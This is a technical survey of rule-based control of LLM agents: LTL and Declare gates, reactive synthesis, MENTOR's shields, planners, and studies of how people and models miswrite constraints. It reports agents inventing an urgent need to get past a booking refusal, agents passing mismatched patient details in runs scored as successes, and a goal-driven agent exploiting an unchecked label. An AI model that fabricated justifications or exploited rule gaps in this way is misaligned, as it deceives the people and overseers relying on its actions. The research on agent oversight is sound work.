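Offline scoring can also test how an agent supports its final answer. Elkoussy and Perez asked three models where certain functions and classes are defined in 16 public code repositories. Their rule required every file name and identifier in the answer to appear in a file the agent had opened. With an ordinary prompt, the two larger models answered about half the questions correctly, but none of those correct answers met the rule.

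Under a stricter prompt, which required the models to answer only from what they had read or refuse, more runs satisfied the rule. Most of the increase came from refusals, which satisfy the rule trivially because they name no files. The share of correct and supported answers stayed below 5 per cent for every model. The rule is also only a rough test of support. When a language model judged the same traces, its verdicts matched the rule's in 78 per cent of cases, which is little better than chance given how rare supported answers were.

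### Training on the score

A gate corrects an agent from outside. Elkoussy and Perez also used the compliance score to train one, Qwen3-4B, with reinforcement learning, in which a model tries a task many times and learns to favour the attempts that earn a higher reward. The reward was

R = 0.5 C + 0.25 A + 0.25 e^(−d)

where C is the compliance score and A is 1 for a correct answer, 0.1 for a wrong answer in the right format and 0 otherwise. The distance d counts the edits that separate the agent's trace from the correct one. The score suits this purpose because it gives partial credit. A model that rarely completes a procedure would learn little from a reward that is nearly always zero.

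Training used 300 short examples with three to eight calls each. The next table compares the model before and after on three test sets.

| Test | Compliance before | Compliance after | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Procedures left out of training | 0.63 | 0.80 | 8% | 46% |
| Known procedures, new tool names | 0.65 | 0.77 | 23% | 62% |
| Full benchmark | 0.56 | 0.78 | 13% | 57% |

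On the full benchmark, the average number of calls fell from 50 to 9. The gain on unfamiliar procedures and tool names suggests that the model learned something about following procedures in general. It is unclear how much of the gain comes from the constraints, because the reward also depended on correct answers and closeness to the correct trace, and Elkoussy and Perez did not train a version without the compliance score. They also trained only one small model, which still failed every task that combined nested loops with branching. Such training can reduce how often a gate has to block a call, but it cannot guarantee that the next call will comply.

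### Constraints that encode a strategy

The rules so far keep an agent from doing harm or make it follow a procedure. The same mechanism can also direct how an agent searches for a solution. *Learning Context-Free Grammars for Grammar-Constrained Decoding via Declarative Agentic Programming with Guarantees* (Cheang, Hulette and colleagues, 2026) presents an example, an agent called Autogrammar that learns the grammar of a specialised query language from the language's documentation and from logs of queries that succeeded or failed. Another model can then use the grammar to check its own queries.

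At each step, a language model can propose a grammar, evaluate a grammar on the examples, add or remove examples, generate test strings, or return the final grammar. If the model picks an action that breaks an LTL rule, the program rejects it and asks again.

Some of the rules concern efficiency. Evaluating a grammar is slow, so the agent may not evaluate the same one twice unless the examples have changed in between. In the notation for finite traces, for every grammar *x*, this is

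G(evaluate(x) → N(¬evaluate(x) W change))

where *change* means that the agent adds or removes an example. Breaking this rule would do no damage beyond wasted time. Another rule sets a deadline: once 120 minutes have passed, the next action must be to return a grammar. The program can enforce this duty because it controls the whole menu and can reject everything else.

The most important safety property is that the agent cannot train on the test data. This needs no rule, because none of the agent's actions gives access to that data. Autogrammar therefore combines a closed world, in which the agent can take only a short list of actions, with constraints on the order of those actions.

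Cheang and colleagues could produce different versions of the agent by changing only the rules. They report that the version with the efficiency rules and the deadline was 3.8 times as fast as the one without, with no significant loss of precision, which here is in effect the share of rejected queries that really were invalid. The speed-up probably reflects the deadline more than the efficiency rules, since the slower version took an average of 461 minutes on Amazon's log-query language, 3.8 times the 120-minute limit. The faster version also produced a much weaker grammar for that language, which caught 18 per cent of invalid queries, down from 56 per cent.

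Strategy rules are as easy to miswrite as safety rules. Cheang and colleagues wanted the agent to generate tests at most once for each grammar, but their printed formula is G(generate(x)) → X G ¬generate(x). The first G ("always") applies only to generate(x), so the formula rules out only a run in which the agent generates tests for that grammar at every step.

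## Obligations and an environment the agent does not control

A gate can enforce R1 by refusing a refund that comes too early. It has no such call to refuse under R2, because a notification could still come at any point before the run ends. Even if the gate refuses to let the run end while a notification is due, the agent can still break R2 by repeating lookups until it reaches its call limit.

An agent that does nothing breaks no prohibition. Anand and colleagues point out that under MENTOR's travel rules, an agent could check the distance and then stop without booking anything. They therefore add an obligation that a booking for the requested route must eventually succeed, so a failed attempt does not count. They use the term "open duty" for an obligation that applies and is still unfulfilled.

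### A refund the agent may be unable to finish

Whether an agent can fulfil a duty often depends on its environment, which is everything in a run that the agent does not decide, such as tool results and customers' replies. A specification is satisfiable if at least one trace complies with it. It is realizable if the agent has a strategy that complies with it whatever the environment does. A strategy is a rule that picks the agent's next action based on what has happened so far.

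Suppose the messaging service behind *notify* can fail, and R2 requires a delivered notification. The trace *verify, refund, notify (delivered)* still complies, so the rules are satisfiable. But once the agent has issued the refund, its compliance depends on a service that may never work again.

The usual way to analyse this is as a game between the agent and the environment. The agent picks an action, the environment picks its result, and the agent wins if it ends the run with every rule satisfied. To keep the graph small, assume that the identity check has succeeded, that refunds always go through and happen at most once, that notifications come only after a refund, and that R3 counts only delivered notifications. Three positions remain:

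- **Ready**: no refund yet. A refund leads to Owing.
- **Owing**: the agent has paid, but the customer doesn't know. *Notify* leads to Settled if the message arrives and back to Owing if it fails.
- **Settled**: the agent has paid and the customer knows.

A program can compute from which positions the agent can be sure of winning:

1. Mark every position where the agent could stop at once and comply. These are Ready and Settled.
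2. Mark any further position where the agent has an action whose every possible result leads to a marked position. Owing does not qualify, because a failed notification leads back to Owing, which is unmarked.
3. Repeat the second step until it adds nothing. Here it adds nothing the first time.

The marked positions form the winning region, and an action is safe if all its results stay inside that region. A refund is unsafe because it leads from Ready to Owing, which is outside the region. The rules are realizable, but only because the agent can decline to pay anyone. Agent-C, the solver-based gate by Kamath and colleagues, would allow the refund because it checks only whether some permitted continuation exists.

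The result changes with the task and with what the organisation assumes about the messaging service.

| Specification | Winning positions | Is the refund safe? |
|---|---|---|
| R1 to R3 | Ready, Settled | no |
| R1 to R3, and the customer must get a refund | Settled | no, and the specification is unrealizable |
| the same, but handing the case to a colleague also fulfils R2 | all three | yes |
| the same as the second row, but *notify* never fails more than twice in a row | all three | yes |

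In the second row, the agent may no longer stop at Ready, so it has no winning strategy from there, although a compliant trace exists. In the third row, the organisation has relaxed the rule to G(refund → F(notify ∨ escalate)), and the agent can always escalate from Owing. Anand and colleagues stress that the formula must state such an alternative explicitly. In the fourth row, the agent wins by retrying up to three times. That strategy works only because R3 counts deliveries; if it counted attempts, the first failure would use up the only notification allowed.

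### Computing a strategy and what it costs

Computing a winning strategy from a temporal formula is called reactive synthesis. The input is the formula and a list of the events the agent controls. For LTLf, the standard method translates the formula into an automaton, makes it deterministic so that each action and result lead to exactly one next state, and solves the game on its states as above. *Multi-Property Synthesis* (2026) calls the operation in the second step of solving the game the controllable predecessor. Because traces are finite, a winning strategy also has to stop at a moment when the formula holds.

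The definitions differ in who moves first. In *Incremental LTLf Synthesis* (2026), the agent does, which suits tool calls because the agent commits to a call before it knows the result. The paper also restates the known result that LTLf synthesis is 2EXPTIME-complete, so the time can grow doubly exponentially with the length of the formula, and no algorithm avoids this in general. For a length n of 5, 2^n is 32, but 2^(2^n) is about 4.3 billion. Each of the first two steps can cause an exponential increase. *On-the-fly Synthesis for LTL over Finite Traces* (2024), which Vardi co-wrote, identifies building the complete automaton as the main bottleneck and proposes solving the game while the automaton is still being built.

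Declare is cheaper. Geatti, Montali and Rivkin (2024), in *Foundations of Reactive Synthesis for Declarative Process Specifications*, showed that synthesis for Declare needs only singly exponential time. They rewrote every template as a formula about the past, to be checked at the last position of the trace. R2, for example, can become

(¬refund S notify) ∨ H ¬refund

where S means "since" and H means "at every position so far". Either no refund has happened since the latest notification, or none has happened at all. The past is already fixed when the automaton reads it, so the automaton never has to track several guesses about the future, and this removes one of the two exponential steps. Each rewritten template is about as long as the original. Geatti and colleagues also show that no such compact rewriting exists for LTLf as a whole.

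Their version of the problem takes two Declare models. One describes how outside parties such as customers will behave, and the other specifies what the organisation guarantees as long as they behave that way. This fits business software, where a customer can often choose only among the actions the system offers. The two sides alternate, taking one action per turn, and either can be given a "do nothing" action so that it can pass.

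### Allowed strategies instead of a single one

Synthesis produces one strategy, but a language model doesn't execute a fixed strategy, and an organisation that uses a language model presumably wants it to exercise some judgement. *Specifying Agent Strategy Spaces via LTL Synthesis* (Aminof, De Giacomo and colleagues, 2026) instead specifies the whole set of strategies that an agent may choose from. In the paper's setting, a manager gives tasks to several agents and can observe their actions but not their reasoning. For each agent, the manager writes down a goal and assumptions about the other agents. The agent may use any strategy that guarantees the goal whenever the others behave as assumed. The assumptions can be nested, so one agent may assume something about what a second agent assumes about a third.

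A program can turn such a specification into a guardrail automaton, which raises an alarm as soon as no allowed strategy could have produced the history so far. The agent's latest move is then to blame. This is stricter than checking the trace. If the refund agent must guarantee R2 and may assume nothing about the messaging service, the automaton raises the alarm when the agent issues the refund, even though a compliant trace is still possible. The same refund is allowed if the refund agent may rely on a separate messaging agent's goal of eventually delivering every message.

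The messaging agent's own goal is harder to monitor. Aminof and colleagues work with infinite traces, so no finite history can refute "eventually p". The organisation could replace "eventually" with a deadline that a monitor can check, such as delivery within three attempts.

Building the guardrail automaton takes doubly exponential time in the worst case, the same as ordinary synthesis for these formulas, so the nested assumptions do not raise the problem's complexity class.

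De Giacomo, Kampik and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Foundations of Agentic Business Process Management*, apply this approach to business processes. In their example, a traveller files an expense claim and labels the trip as customer-facing or internal. An expense handler checks the documents for customer-facing trips and can approve the claim, deny it or send it back. A manager approves or denies claims for internal trips. The traveller wants approval, and the handler wants to approve well-documented claims and to deny or return the others. They compare three settings:

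- One controller decides for everyone. It can guarantee all the goals, for example by sending well-documented claims to the handler and the rest to the manager, who approves them.
- Each agent decides for itself under stated assumptions. If the traveller assumes that the manager denies everything and that the handler returns weak claims, only the customer-facing route can work.
- Each agent assumes only that the others do their best to reach their own goals. The traveller then labels poorly documented trips as internal, because the handler might simply deny them.

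De Giacomo and colleagues say that the traveller in the second setting can guarantee approval. The printed rules do not support this, because they allow the documents to stay poor after every resubmission, so the claim could go back and forth forever, just as a notification could fail forever. In the first and third settings, the traveller also chooses the label based on the quality of the documents, not the kind of trip. The process cannot check the label, and no rule requires it to be accurate. An agent with a goal may exploit whatever the rules leave open, so adding goals to a specification makes missing rules more harmful.

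If no strategy guarantees a goal, De Giacomo and colleagues use best-effort strategies. One strategy dominates another if it reaches the goal in every case where the other does and in at least one more. A best-effort strategy is one that no other strategy dominates, and at least one always exists. For the refund agent, trying once more after one failed notification dominates giving up.

Their worst-case complexity is also doubly exponential. They add that such bounds are often a poor guide to typical cases, and that tools for LTLf synthesis scale well in practice.

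### MENTOR's game graph

MENTOR applies the game approach to language-model agents. A language model translates a written manual into temporal formulas and conditions on arguments. A program then turns the formulas into a game graph, which it builds once per manual and reuses for every task. Each position in the graph represents the requirements that the rest of the run must meet.

The program uses the graph to compute a strategy template, which labels the calls available at each position. A call is *unsafe* if it breaks a requirement immediately or makes a later breach unavoidable. A call is *progressing* if it brings the agent closer to fulfilling an open duty. The agent may make any safe call, even one that makes no progress. The agent ends the run with the call *done*, which is unsafe while a duty is open.

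Anand and colleagues illustrate this with a user who wants a business-class trip from Toronto to Chicago and gives no urgent reason. The manual allows business class only if there is an urgent reason and no economy seat is left.

1. The agent tries to book a train and then a flight. Both calls are unsafe before the distance check, so MENTOR blocks them and proposes the check.
2. The check returns 700 kilometres. Booking a train or a flight is now progressing.
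3. The agent tries to book business class. The template allows a flight, but the condition on the arguments fails. An SMT solver keeps the route fixed and searches for a permitted class, and MENTOR proposes the same booking in economy.
4. The economy booking succeeds, which fulfils the duty, and *done* becomes available.

The repair in the third step matters because a refusal alone can lead an agent to lie. Without a gate, agents often invented an urgent need after the booking tool rejected business class and returned a message that one was required. With MENTOR, an agent did this in only one run, and MENTOR blocked the call because the user had stated no such need.

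MENTOR can deliver its verdicts in two ways. The *prompt shield* adds text to the tool's output. After a blocked call, the text quotes the rule and proposes a call, and after a permitted call it lists any open duties. The *token shield* also changes the probabilities of the model's next token. If p is a token's original probability, the new value before rescaling is

- 0 if the token can lead only to unsafe calls,
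- p + 0.5b if it continues a progressing call,
- p otherwise.

The counter b starts at 1 and rises with each step that passes without the progressing call. For example, if a single token with a probability of 10 per cent gets the boost and no token is masked, its probability rises to 40 per cent at first and to 55 per cent one step later. MENTOR still checks the finished call, because arguments that are acceptable separately can break a rule together.

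None of this guarantees that the agent fulfils its duties. If every booking fails, no strategy can complete the trip. MENTOR also stops blocking *done* after a set number of calls (25 on MANTRA, the main benchmark), so a run can end with a duty unfulfilled.

### Results with and without guidance

Anand and colleagues tested MENTOR on four domains of MANTRA and two of AgentOrca. Their main measure, Pass^5, is the chance that an agent completes a task and complies with the manual in all five runs, averaged over the tasks. Each cell gives this percentage without a gate, with the prompt shield and with the token shield, in that order. The first four columns are the MANTRA domains. Sneaky Sasquatch includes tasks such as treating a patient with the right food. The token shield needs access to token probabilities, so it was available only for the four open-weight models.

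| Model | Operations | Sneaky Sasquatch | Retail | Airline | Bank | Healthcare |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1-8B | 0 / 21 / 38 | 7 / 9 / 42 | 5 / 18 / 30 | 34 / 36 / 57 | 0 / 76 / 43 | 0 / 85 / 59 |
| Qwen3-8B | 28 / 64 / 55 | 44 / 77 / 37 | 16 / 28 / 40 | 32 / 57 / 61 | 37 / 80 / 63 | 23 / 92 / 79 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 62 / 72 / 66 | 56 / 65 / 58 | 39 / 40 / 18 | 50 / 64 / 55 | 82 / 90 / 84 | 87 / 92 / 90 |
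| Gemma-4-E4B | 55 / 77 / 57 | 42 / 79 / 65 | 18 / 25 / 25 | 41 / 66 / 50 | 33 / 80 / 67 | 15 / 82 / 74 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 62 / 77 / – | 49 / 63 / – | 21 / 40 / – | 34 / 61 / – | – | – |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 64 / 72 / – | 58 / 72 / – | 23 / 26 / – | 55 / 64 / – | – | – |

The prompt shield raised every score, though some by only a point or two. With it, the small Qwen3-8B scored at least as high in all four MANTRA domains as Claude Haiku 4.5 did without a gate. The individual figures are noisy. Without a gate, Qwen3-8B scored 28 per cent on Operations in this comparison but 45 per cent in the paper's main results. The average baselines for the open-weight models were closer, at 33 and 30 per cent.

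The token shield helped Llama 3.1 most on MANTRA, because that model often ignored advice. In one task, the agent had to check the inventory before giving a patient food. The prompt shield blocked the call to give food and suggested the check, but the agent repeated the blocked call and never treated the patient. The token shield prevented the model from writing that call, and the agent then checked the inventory and gave the patient cheese. For stronger models, the token shield was usually worse than the prompt shield, and it lowered Qwen3.6's retail score from 39 to 18 per cent.

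Anand and colleagues tested whether guidance adds anything to blocking by comparing MENTOR with AgentSpec, whose rules in this test only blocked calls. Claude Opus 5 wrote the rules for both. Averaged over the four open-weight models and the four MANTRA domains, Pass^5 was 32 per cent without a gate, 32 or 33 per cent with AgentSpec, depending on how Claude wrote the rules, and 47 per cent with MENTOR. AgentSpec did better than MENTOR in two of the sixteen combinations of model and domain. The comparison does not completely isolate the effect of guidance, because AgentSpec interprets text with fixed keywords while MENTOR uses a language model.

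Individual runs suggest why blocking helped so little. On one business-class task, AgentSpec blocked the forbidden booking in 13 of 20 runs, and in 5 runs the agent never booked a flight. On another task, DynaGuard blocked 50 calls in a row, including harmless searches, because it wrongly required the agent to get the user's confirmation first.

MENTOR also depends on a language model, the labeler, which translates the task and any free-text tool results into facts that the rules can use, such as "500 kilometres or more". With GPT-4.1 as the labeler, Qwen3-8B solved 80 per cent of Sneaky Sasquatch tasks three times out of three, but with Gemma 4 it solved only 7 per cent that reliably. The choice of labeler hardly mattered on retail tasks. A small model that Anand and colleagues fine-tuned on GPT-4.1's labels came close to GPT-4.1 overall.

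They also found that one benchmark missed violations that MENTOR prevents. In SOP-Bench's patient-intake tasks, an agent must look up a patient's details, such as insurance status, and pass them on when it registers the patient. The benchmark does not check what the agent passes on. In 68 per cent of the runs it counted as successes for Qwen3-8B without a gate, the agent registered a patient with details that did not match the lookups. With the prompt shield, this never happened in a successful run.

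MENTOR controls an agent's tool calls but not what the agent writes to people, so Anand and colleagues do not consider it applicable to tasks that require a conversation. A refund agent would need another way to control what it writes to customers.

### Planning the rest of a run

A template labels the next call. A planner can compute the whole remainder of a run, and it can take numbers and deadlines into account. Wittlinger, Acitelli and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Autonomous Process Execution within a Multi-Perspective Constraint Frame via Numeric Planning*, combine drawn workflows with Declare constraints that have conditions on data and time. Their example is a British guideline for treating hip fractures. The drawn part leads from assessment through surgery to discharge. Three constraints add that

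- surgery must follow within 36 hours of the assessment if the patient's temperature is at most 37 °C,
- patients who weigh 100 kilograms or more need at least 100 micrograms of anaesthetic at least two hours before surgery,
- no X-ray may take place after the decision to operate.

The program turns the workflow and every constraint into automata with conditions on data and a clock. The planner then searches for the lowest-weight sequence of actions that extends the recorded prefix, which it cannot change, and leaves every automaton in an accepting state. If the prefix already breaks a constraint, or the constraints conflict, the planner can reset an automaton to its initial state. Each reset adds a weight that the user sets, so violations are possible but discouraged.

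Suppose the hospital assessed a patient at hour 0 with a temperature of 37 °C, decided to operate at hour 4 and took an X-ray at hour 16. The X-ray breaks the third constraint, so the planner has to include one reset, but it can still meet the other two constraints. If the patient weighs 110 kilograms, the planner can schedule a sufficient dose of anaesthetic, wait two hours and schedule surgery before hour 36. In the researchers' tests, a reset added a penalty of 1,000 and each unit of waiting added 10, so the planner would wait two hours rather than break another constraint.

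Wittlinger and colleagues tested 336 artificial configurations, with four workflows, one to seven constraints and prefixes of up to four events. Preparing the problem for the planner took about 2 to 34 seconds, and the search almost always took less than one second. Preparation time grew with the number of constraints and parallel branches. The models were small, and the tests did not include a language-model agent. For an agent that needs a new plan after every unexpected result, half a minute of preparation could be a serious delay.

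A conditional constraint applies only when its condition holds, so minimising cost may produce a plan in which the condition never holds. This is harmless if the agent controls the value that the condition depends on. But a plan might avoid the 36-hour deadline by relying on the patient having a fever at the next assessment, which the agent cannot control.

The planner treats each action as having a single, known result. It therefore finds the lowest-cost continuation that satisfies the constraints, but not a strategy that works whatever happens. In the refund example, it would plan a refund followed by a successful notification, with no provision for the message failing. Wittlinger and colleagues leave such uncertainty to future work and suggest probabilistic planning. That would suit many real services better than the game does, because it can represent a messaging service that fails one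 time in a hundred, whereas the game treats the service as an opponent.

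## How people and language models miswrite constraints

A gate, solver or planner enforces the formula it receives, even if that formula differs from what the organisation meant, and often nothing shows that the rule is wrong. Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues (2022) took up this problem in *Little Tricky Logic* after a research talk on robot planning. The speaker's short introduction to LTL contained an error, and neither the speaker nor the audience, who had some knowledge of the logic, noticed it.

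### Writing, reading and matching

The study tested whether people could turn an English sentence into a formula (writing), put a formula into English (reading), and decide whether a given trace satisfies a given formula (matching). Most questions concerned a panel with a red, a green and a blue light. After a first round that collected likely mistakes, the main rounds tested 57 students on an applied logic course, 29 researchers who had encountered LTL before, and 11 more students who explained their reasoning aloud. In the writing task, both groups of students got 47 per cent of the formulas wrong, and the researchers got 28 per cent wrong. In the reading task, the two student groups got 23 and 24 per cent of answers wrong, and the researchers got 15 per cent wrong.

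A later study by Greenman and colleagues also covered finite traces and collected more than 3,000 answers from five surveys. Two surveys tested LTLf on students at a British university who had recently had a lecture on it, and a third tested it on specialists in finite-trace logics at a symposium. The other two tested American students on ordinary LTL, before and after their first lecture on it. The table gives the percentage of wrong answers.

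| Group | Matching | Reading | Writing |
|---|---|---|---|
| British students, 2023 (22 people) | 2 | 16 | 21 |
| British students, 2024 (18) | 3 | 16 | 25 |
| Symposium (24) | 8 | 20 | 34 |
| American students, before the lecture (31) | 27 | 48 | 66 |
| American students, after the lecture (24) | 20 | 39 | 63 |

In every group, matching was the easiest task and writing the hardest. The rows are not strictly comparable, because the groups answered different sets of questions. The specialists had only 15 minutes during a conference, though some finished later, while the British students did the survey as homework. Eleven people at the symposium claimed particular knowledge of LTLf. Still, a third is a high error rate for requests as simple as "Red is on exactly once". The percentages count answers, not people, and the LTLf surveys asked for each formula in both logics, so one misunderstanding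 could produce two wrong answers.

### Errors on the refund rules

The most common writing error in the LTL study was a missing "always". Every writing question drew at least one answer with this mistake. Suppose a developer writes R2 as

refund → F notify

without the G in front. A program evaluates a formula at the first position of the trace, so this version applies only if the very first action is a refund. The trace *verify, refund* begins with a verification, so it passes, and the customer never hears about the payment. Alongside R1, the mistaken rule has no effect at all. It can reject only runs that begin with a refund, and R1 already forbids those.

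A reviewer could easily overlook a missing "always", because people tend to supply it themselves. The formula Red → X X X Red concerns only the first moment, but four of the researchers and four of the eleven students who spoke aloud read it as a rule about every moment.

Another frequent error concerns what happened earlier in the trace. For "Red is on exactly once", 14 people in the later study wrote a formula that, applied to refunds, becomes

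F(refund ∧ X G ¬refund)

The formula means that at some point there is a refund with no other refund after it. The last refund in a run always meets this condition, however many came before, so the trace *verify, refund, refund, notify* passes. Adding this formula to R1, R2 and R3 would therefore not prevent double payments. A correct version is F refund ∧ G(refund → ¬X F refund), which applies the condition to every refund.

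Four answers from researchers in the LTL study contained the same mistake. Greenman and colleagues suggest that these researchers expected "eventually" to pick out the first time a condition holds and test the rest of the formula at that time. Greenman and colleagues found the same assumption in a published robotics paper, and they propose that designers of new languages add an operator that works this way.

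Other errors make a rule too strict. Leaving out the "eventually" in R2 gives G(refund → notify), which requires the notification to happen at the same position as the refund. Since each position holds only one action, this forbids all refunds. Confusing the two versions of "until" is also common. Half of the 57 students and nine of the eleven read the strong version as if its second part need never happen. A reviewer with this misconception would approve (¬refund) U verify as a version of R1, even though it requires a verification in every run.

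Some errors arise only because traces end. Suppose an agent should alternate between searching and reading, and the developer writes

G(search → X(read ∧ X search))

Each search requires another search two actions later, which requires another, and so on, so no finite run that contains a search can comply. In seven answers to the LTLf surveys, one of them from the symposium, respondents missed this in a formula of the same shape and wrote only that the trace needed at least three states.

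Mistakes that make a constraint too strict are easier to discover in use. If a gate blocks every refund, customers complain on the first day. A rule that allows too much produces no refusals, so the organisation may learn of the mistake only after the damage. Testing with a tool may not reveal it either. Greenman and colleagues point out that if the system and the formula are wrong in the same way, the tool finds no counterexample.

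Published agent rules contain similar mistakes. In the formula by Cheang and colleagues, an "always" covers too little, and the example by Xavier and colleagues puts the approval after the deployment. The surveys probably understate the difficulty of writing real policies, because their questions used short sentences about three lights. But the respondents worked without the checking tools a developer would normally have.

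### Judging what a specification permits

Before an organisation adopts its rules, somebody should check whether every run they permit is acceptable. In *STL*, Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023) tested 62 people on a similar task. Participants saw a starting position in a game of capture the flag and a specification for the blue team's plans. The specifications used signal temporal logic, which adds numerical conditions and time windows to the familiar operators. Participants had to decide whether every plan that met the specification would win the game, some permitted plan would lose, or no plan could meet the specification. Each person judged 30 cases and earned money for correct answers.

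Participants were right in 45 per cent of cases on average, compared with 33 per cent for guessing evenly among the three answers. They were right more often than wrong when a specification guaranteed a win, but the reverse held when it permitted a losing plan. Siu and colleagues suspect that many participants stopped checking once they had found one winning plan. A shop manager would make the same mistake by approving R1 to R3 because *verify, lookup, refund, notify* passes, without looking for the double refund.

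Familiarity with formal methods was weakly correlated with higher accuracy (0.28). The 13 participants who were familiar with them were about equally confident whether they were right or wrong. Participants saw some specifications as formulas, some as indented English text and some as decision trees. They preferred the English, but the format made no significant difference to their accuracy, so unfamiliar symbols cannot fully explain the errors.

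The 45 per cent result weakens a common argument for formal rules, that people can easily check them. Siu and colleagues found 25 papers from 2012 to 2022 that called temporal specifications interpretable or transparent, and none had tested the claim on anyone but their own authors. The game was new to everyone, however, so the 45 per cent figure doesn't estimate how well a compliance officer would review her own company's rules.

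They suggest showing example runs next to a specification, and asking people to choose between several specifications instead of approving one. The matching results support the first idea, because judging one trace was much easier than writing or reading a formula. But Siu and colleagues reanalysed the matching answers from the LTL study and found that respondents had more trouble recognising a trace that violated a formula than one that satisfied it.

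### What templates repair

With Declare's templates, a modeller picks response(refund, notify) and the program supplies the G and the F. If the library's formula is right, the modeller can't leave out an "always" or an "eventually", or use the wrong kind of "until". Software engineers have a similar collection, called property specification patterns, drawn from industrial and academic examples. In a controlled experiment in 2019, Czepa, Amiri and colleagues compared how understandable compliance rules are in these patterns, in LTL and in Event Processing Language, which is used to query streams of events. Anand and colleagues cite that experiment and the LTL study as evidence that translating a manual into formal constraints is hard even for experts.

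A modeller using templates must still choose the right one and fill it in correctly. Precedence(verify, refund) expresses R1, but response(verify, refund) requires the agent to refund every customer it verifies. Precedence(refund, verify) allows a refund without verification and forbids any verification before the refund. The order of the names is easy to get wrong, especially because Agent-C's *Before* predicate reverses Declare's order. Templates also don't specify whether a failed identity check counts as *verify*.

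Replacing symbols with English words can introduce new errors. In one round of the LTL study, students used a language that calls the "next" operator *after*. Some wrote "Red after (not Red)" to say that the light goes off in the following state, as one would in English. But in that language *after* applies only to what follows it, and at the time a space before it meant "and", so the formula was valid but had the wrong meaning. The teachers renamed the operator *next_state*, which seems to have helped, and the language's maintainers agreed that a space should no longer mean "and".

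Templates also limit what people can express. *U-Define* (Lee, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that the team's earlier planning tool, VeriPlan, was too rigid because users had to fill in ready-made rule templates. Their new tool accepts a rule in ordinary English and uses a language model to translate it into LTL.

### Translation by language models

Such translation is generally called autoformalization. In *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code*, Mondl, Maisel and Brock (2026) argue that language models have made it practical by reducing the effort of writing specifications by hand, which had long kept formal methods from wider use. Anand and colleagues classify the resulting system as one in which a language model extracts the rules in advance and ordinary code enforces them.

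Older test results for such translation look excellent. English, Walker and colleagues (2025), in *Verifiable Natural Language to Linear Temporal Logic Translation*, report that systems often matched the reference formula exactly in more than 90 per cent of cases. But most of these tests left out part of the job. Take the sentence "no refund before an identity check". A typical system handles it in three steps:

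1. *Lifting* replaces the phrases about actions with placeholders: "no prop1 before prop2".
2. *Translation* turns the result into a formula: (¬prop1) W prop2.
3. *Grounding* ties each placeholder to something in the actual system. Here prop1 should become a call to the refund tool, and prop2 a successful verification of the same customer.

The high scores mostly measure whether a formula is correct while its propositions are still placeholders. *GinSign* (2025) uses two scores, logical equivalence and grounded equivalence. A formula such as prop1 → F prop2 can get full marks for logical equivalence even if prop1 and prop2 are defined wrongly, but grounded equivalence also requires the right definitions.

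English and colleagues built VLTL-Bench, a benchmark that tests each step in warehouse, traffic-light, and search-and-rescue settings. In the warehouse, "drop off the long chair to the loading dock" has to become deliver(bench, loading_dock). The rescue setting includes an action called *avoid*, as in avoid(active_gas_leak), because a translator might mistake the word for the operator "never". Existing systems lifted and translated reliably, but accuracy fell sharply when they also had to ground the formula. Those systems are older and weaker than the models that now write rules for agents, but the distinction between translating and grounding still matters because a gate needs a grounded formula.

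U-Define's errors follow the same pattern. Its translator is a fine-tuned LLaMA 7B, a small model by current standards. Lee and colleagues compared its translations of 36 rules from their user study with translations that one of them wrote and another checked. They found no mistakes in the temporal operators. In 13 cases the model used a wrong name for an action or condition, and in four it added needless detail to a name. In another four it dropped an "and" or an "or". For example, the rule that the cook must get at least one snack during cooking should translate to F(cooking_active ∧ snack_given). The model produced F(snack_given), which a snack after dinner would satisfy.

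The reported accuracy of 83 per cent is the average similarity between the two formulas as strings of characters, which is a poor measure of whether they mean the same thing. R2 without its G and brackets differs from the correct formula by three characters out of 20, so it scores 85 per cent. A correct formula that uses a longer name for the same action could score much lower.

People and machines seem to make different mistakes, since people mostly got operators wrong and the language model mostly got names wrong. Part of this difference comes from the tests, because people in the studies with coloured lights had no names to ground, so those studies could not have revealed that kind of error.

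### Reading the rule back

U-Define tries to catch mistranslations by turning each formula back into English and asking the user to approve it. A user who disagrees deletes the rule and enters it again. The tool then checks whether a language model's plan for a holiday, a wedding or a dinner party obeys the approved rules. Users can also enter "soft" preferences, and a second language model judges whether the plan meets them without using a formula.

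Twelve people tried the tool. They found it more useful and more satisfying with both kinds of constraint than with neither. But six were frustrated with the strict rules because the translator had mistranslated a rule or the checker had failed to detect a violation. Participants tolerated an occasional miss on a preference, but one called a single missed strict rule "a deal breaker". In a second study, six professionals planned tasks from their own work, such as a construction schedule or a grant budget. They relied mainly on strict rules and found them easier to state than preferences, because the rules came from budgets, deadlines and regulations.

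Because of how people read formulas, reading one back in English can hide an error. In natural English, both refund → F notify and the correct R2 become "if there is a refund, a notification must follow", so a user who approves that sentence has approved both formulas without seeing that the first is missing "always". Greenman and colleagues saw something similar when they asked for English translations. A person can translate "Red U Green" as "Red is on until Green is on" without showing whether she understands the operator, which is one reason they added the matching task.

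### Generated rules at the gate

A more direct test is to run an agent behind a gate that enforces the generated rules. Kamath and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write Agent-C's rules from the shop's policy in English. With Qwen3-8B as the agent, the generated and handwritten rules both produced full conformance and success on 42 per cent of the retail tasks. The generated rules tended to include extra checks that the handwritten set already covered in its rules for other tools.

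Equal task success suggests that the generated rules did not block more legitimate work. Full conformance is weaker evidence, because it would reveal a translation error only if someone judged the runs against a separate reading of the policy. Kamath and colleagues also tested the generated rules on only one model and only with ordinary customers. A gap in the rules would be more likely to show up in their malicious cases, where the customer looks for one.

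Anand and colleagues built a more elaborate process for MENTOR, with three language-model agents. The *translator* turns the manual and the list of tools into temporal formulas and conditions on arguments. Separately, the *evaluator* writes test traces from the manual, including the tools' results, and labels each as compliant or not. A program then applies the formulas to the traces and reports every disagreement with the labels. The translator can revise the formula or contest the label by citing the manual, and the evaluator reviews any label that is contested. The *orchestrator* coordinates the revisions and settles any remaining disputes. The loop ends when the formulas and labels agree, or after a fixed number of rounds.

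Anand and colleagues tested how much the choice of model matters by having different models write the rules for two domains. They measured the percentage of tasks that an agent behind MENTOR's prompt shield completed compliantly in all three runs. The table shows the results for three of the rule-writing models.

| Domain and agent | Rules by Claude Opus 5 | Rules by Claude Sonnet | Rules by GPT-5.5 |
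|---|---|---|---|
| Operations, Llama 3.1 | 38 | 9 | 47 |
| Operations, Qwen3 | 64 | 34 | 68 |
| Operations, Gemma 4 | 75 | 68 | 79 |
| Retail, Llama 3.1 | 28 | 25 | 9 |
| Retail, Qwen3 | 39 | 46 | 39 |
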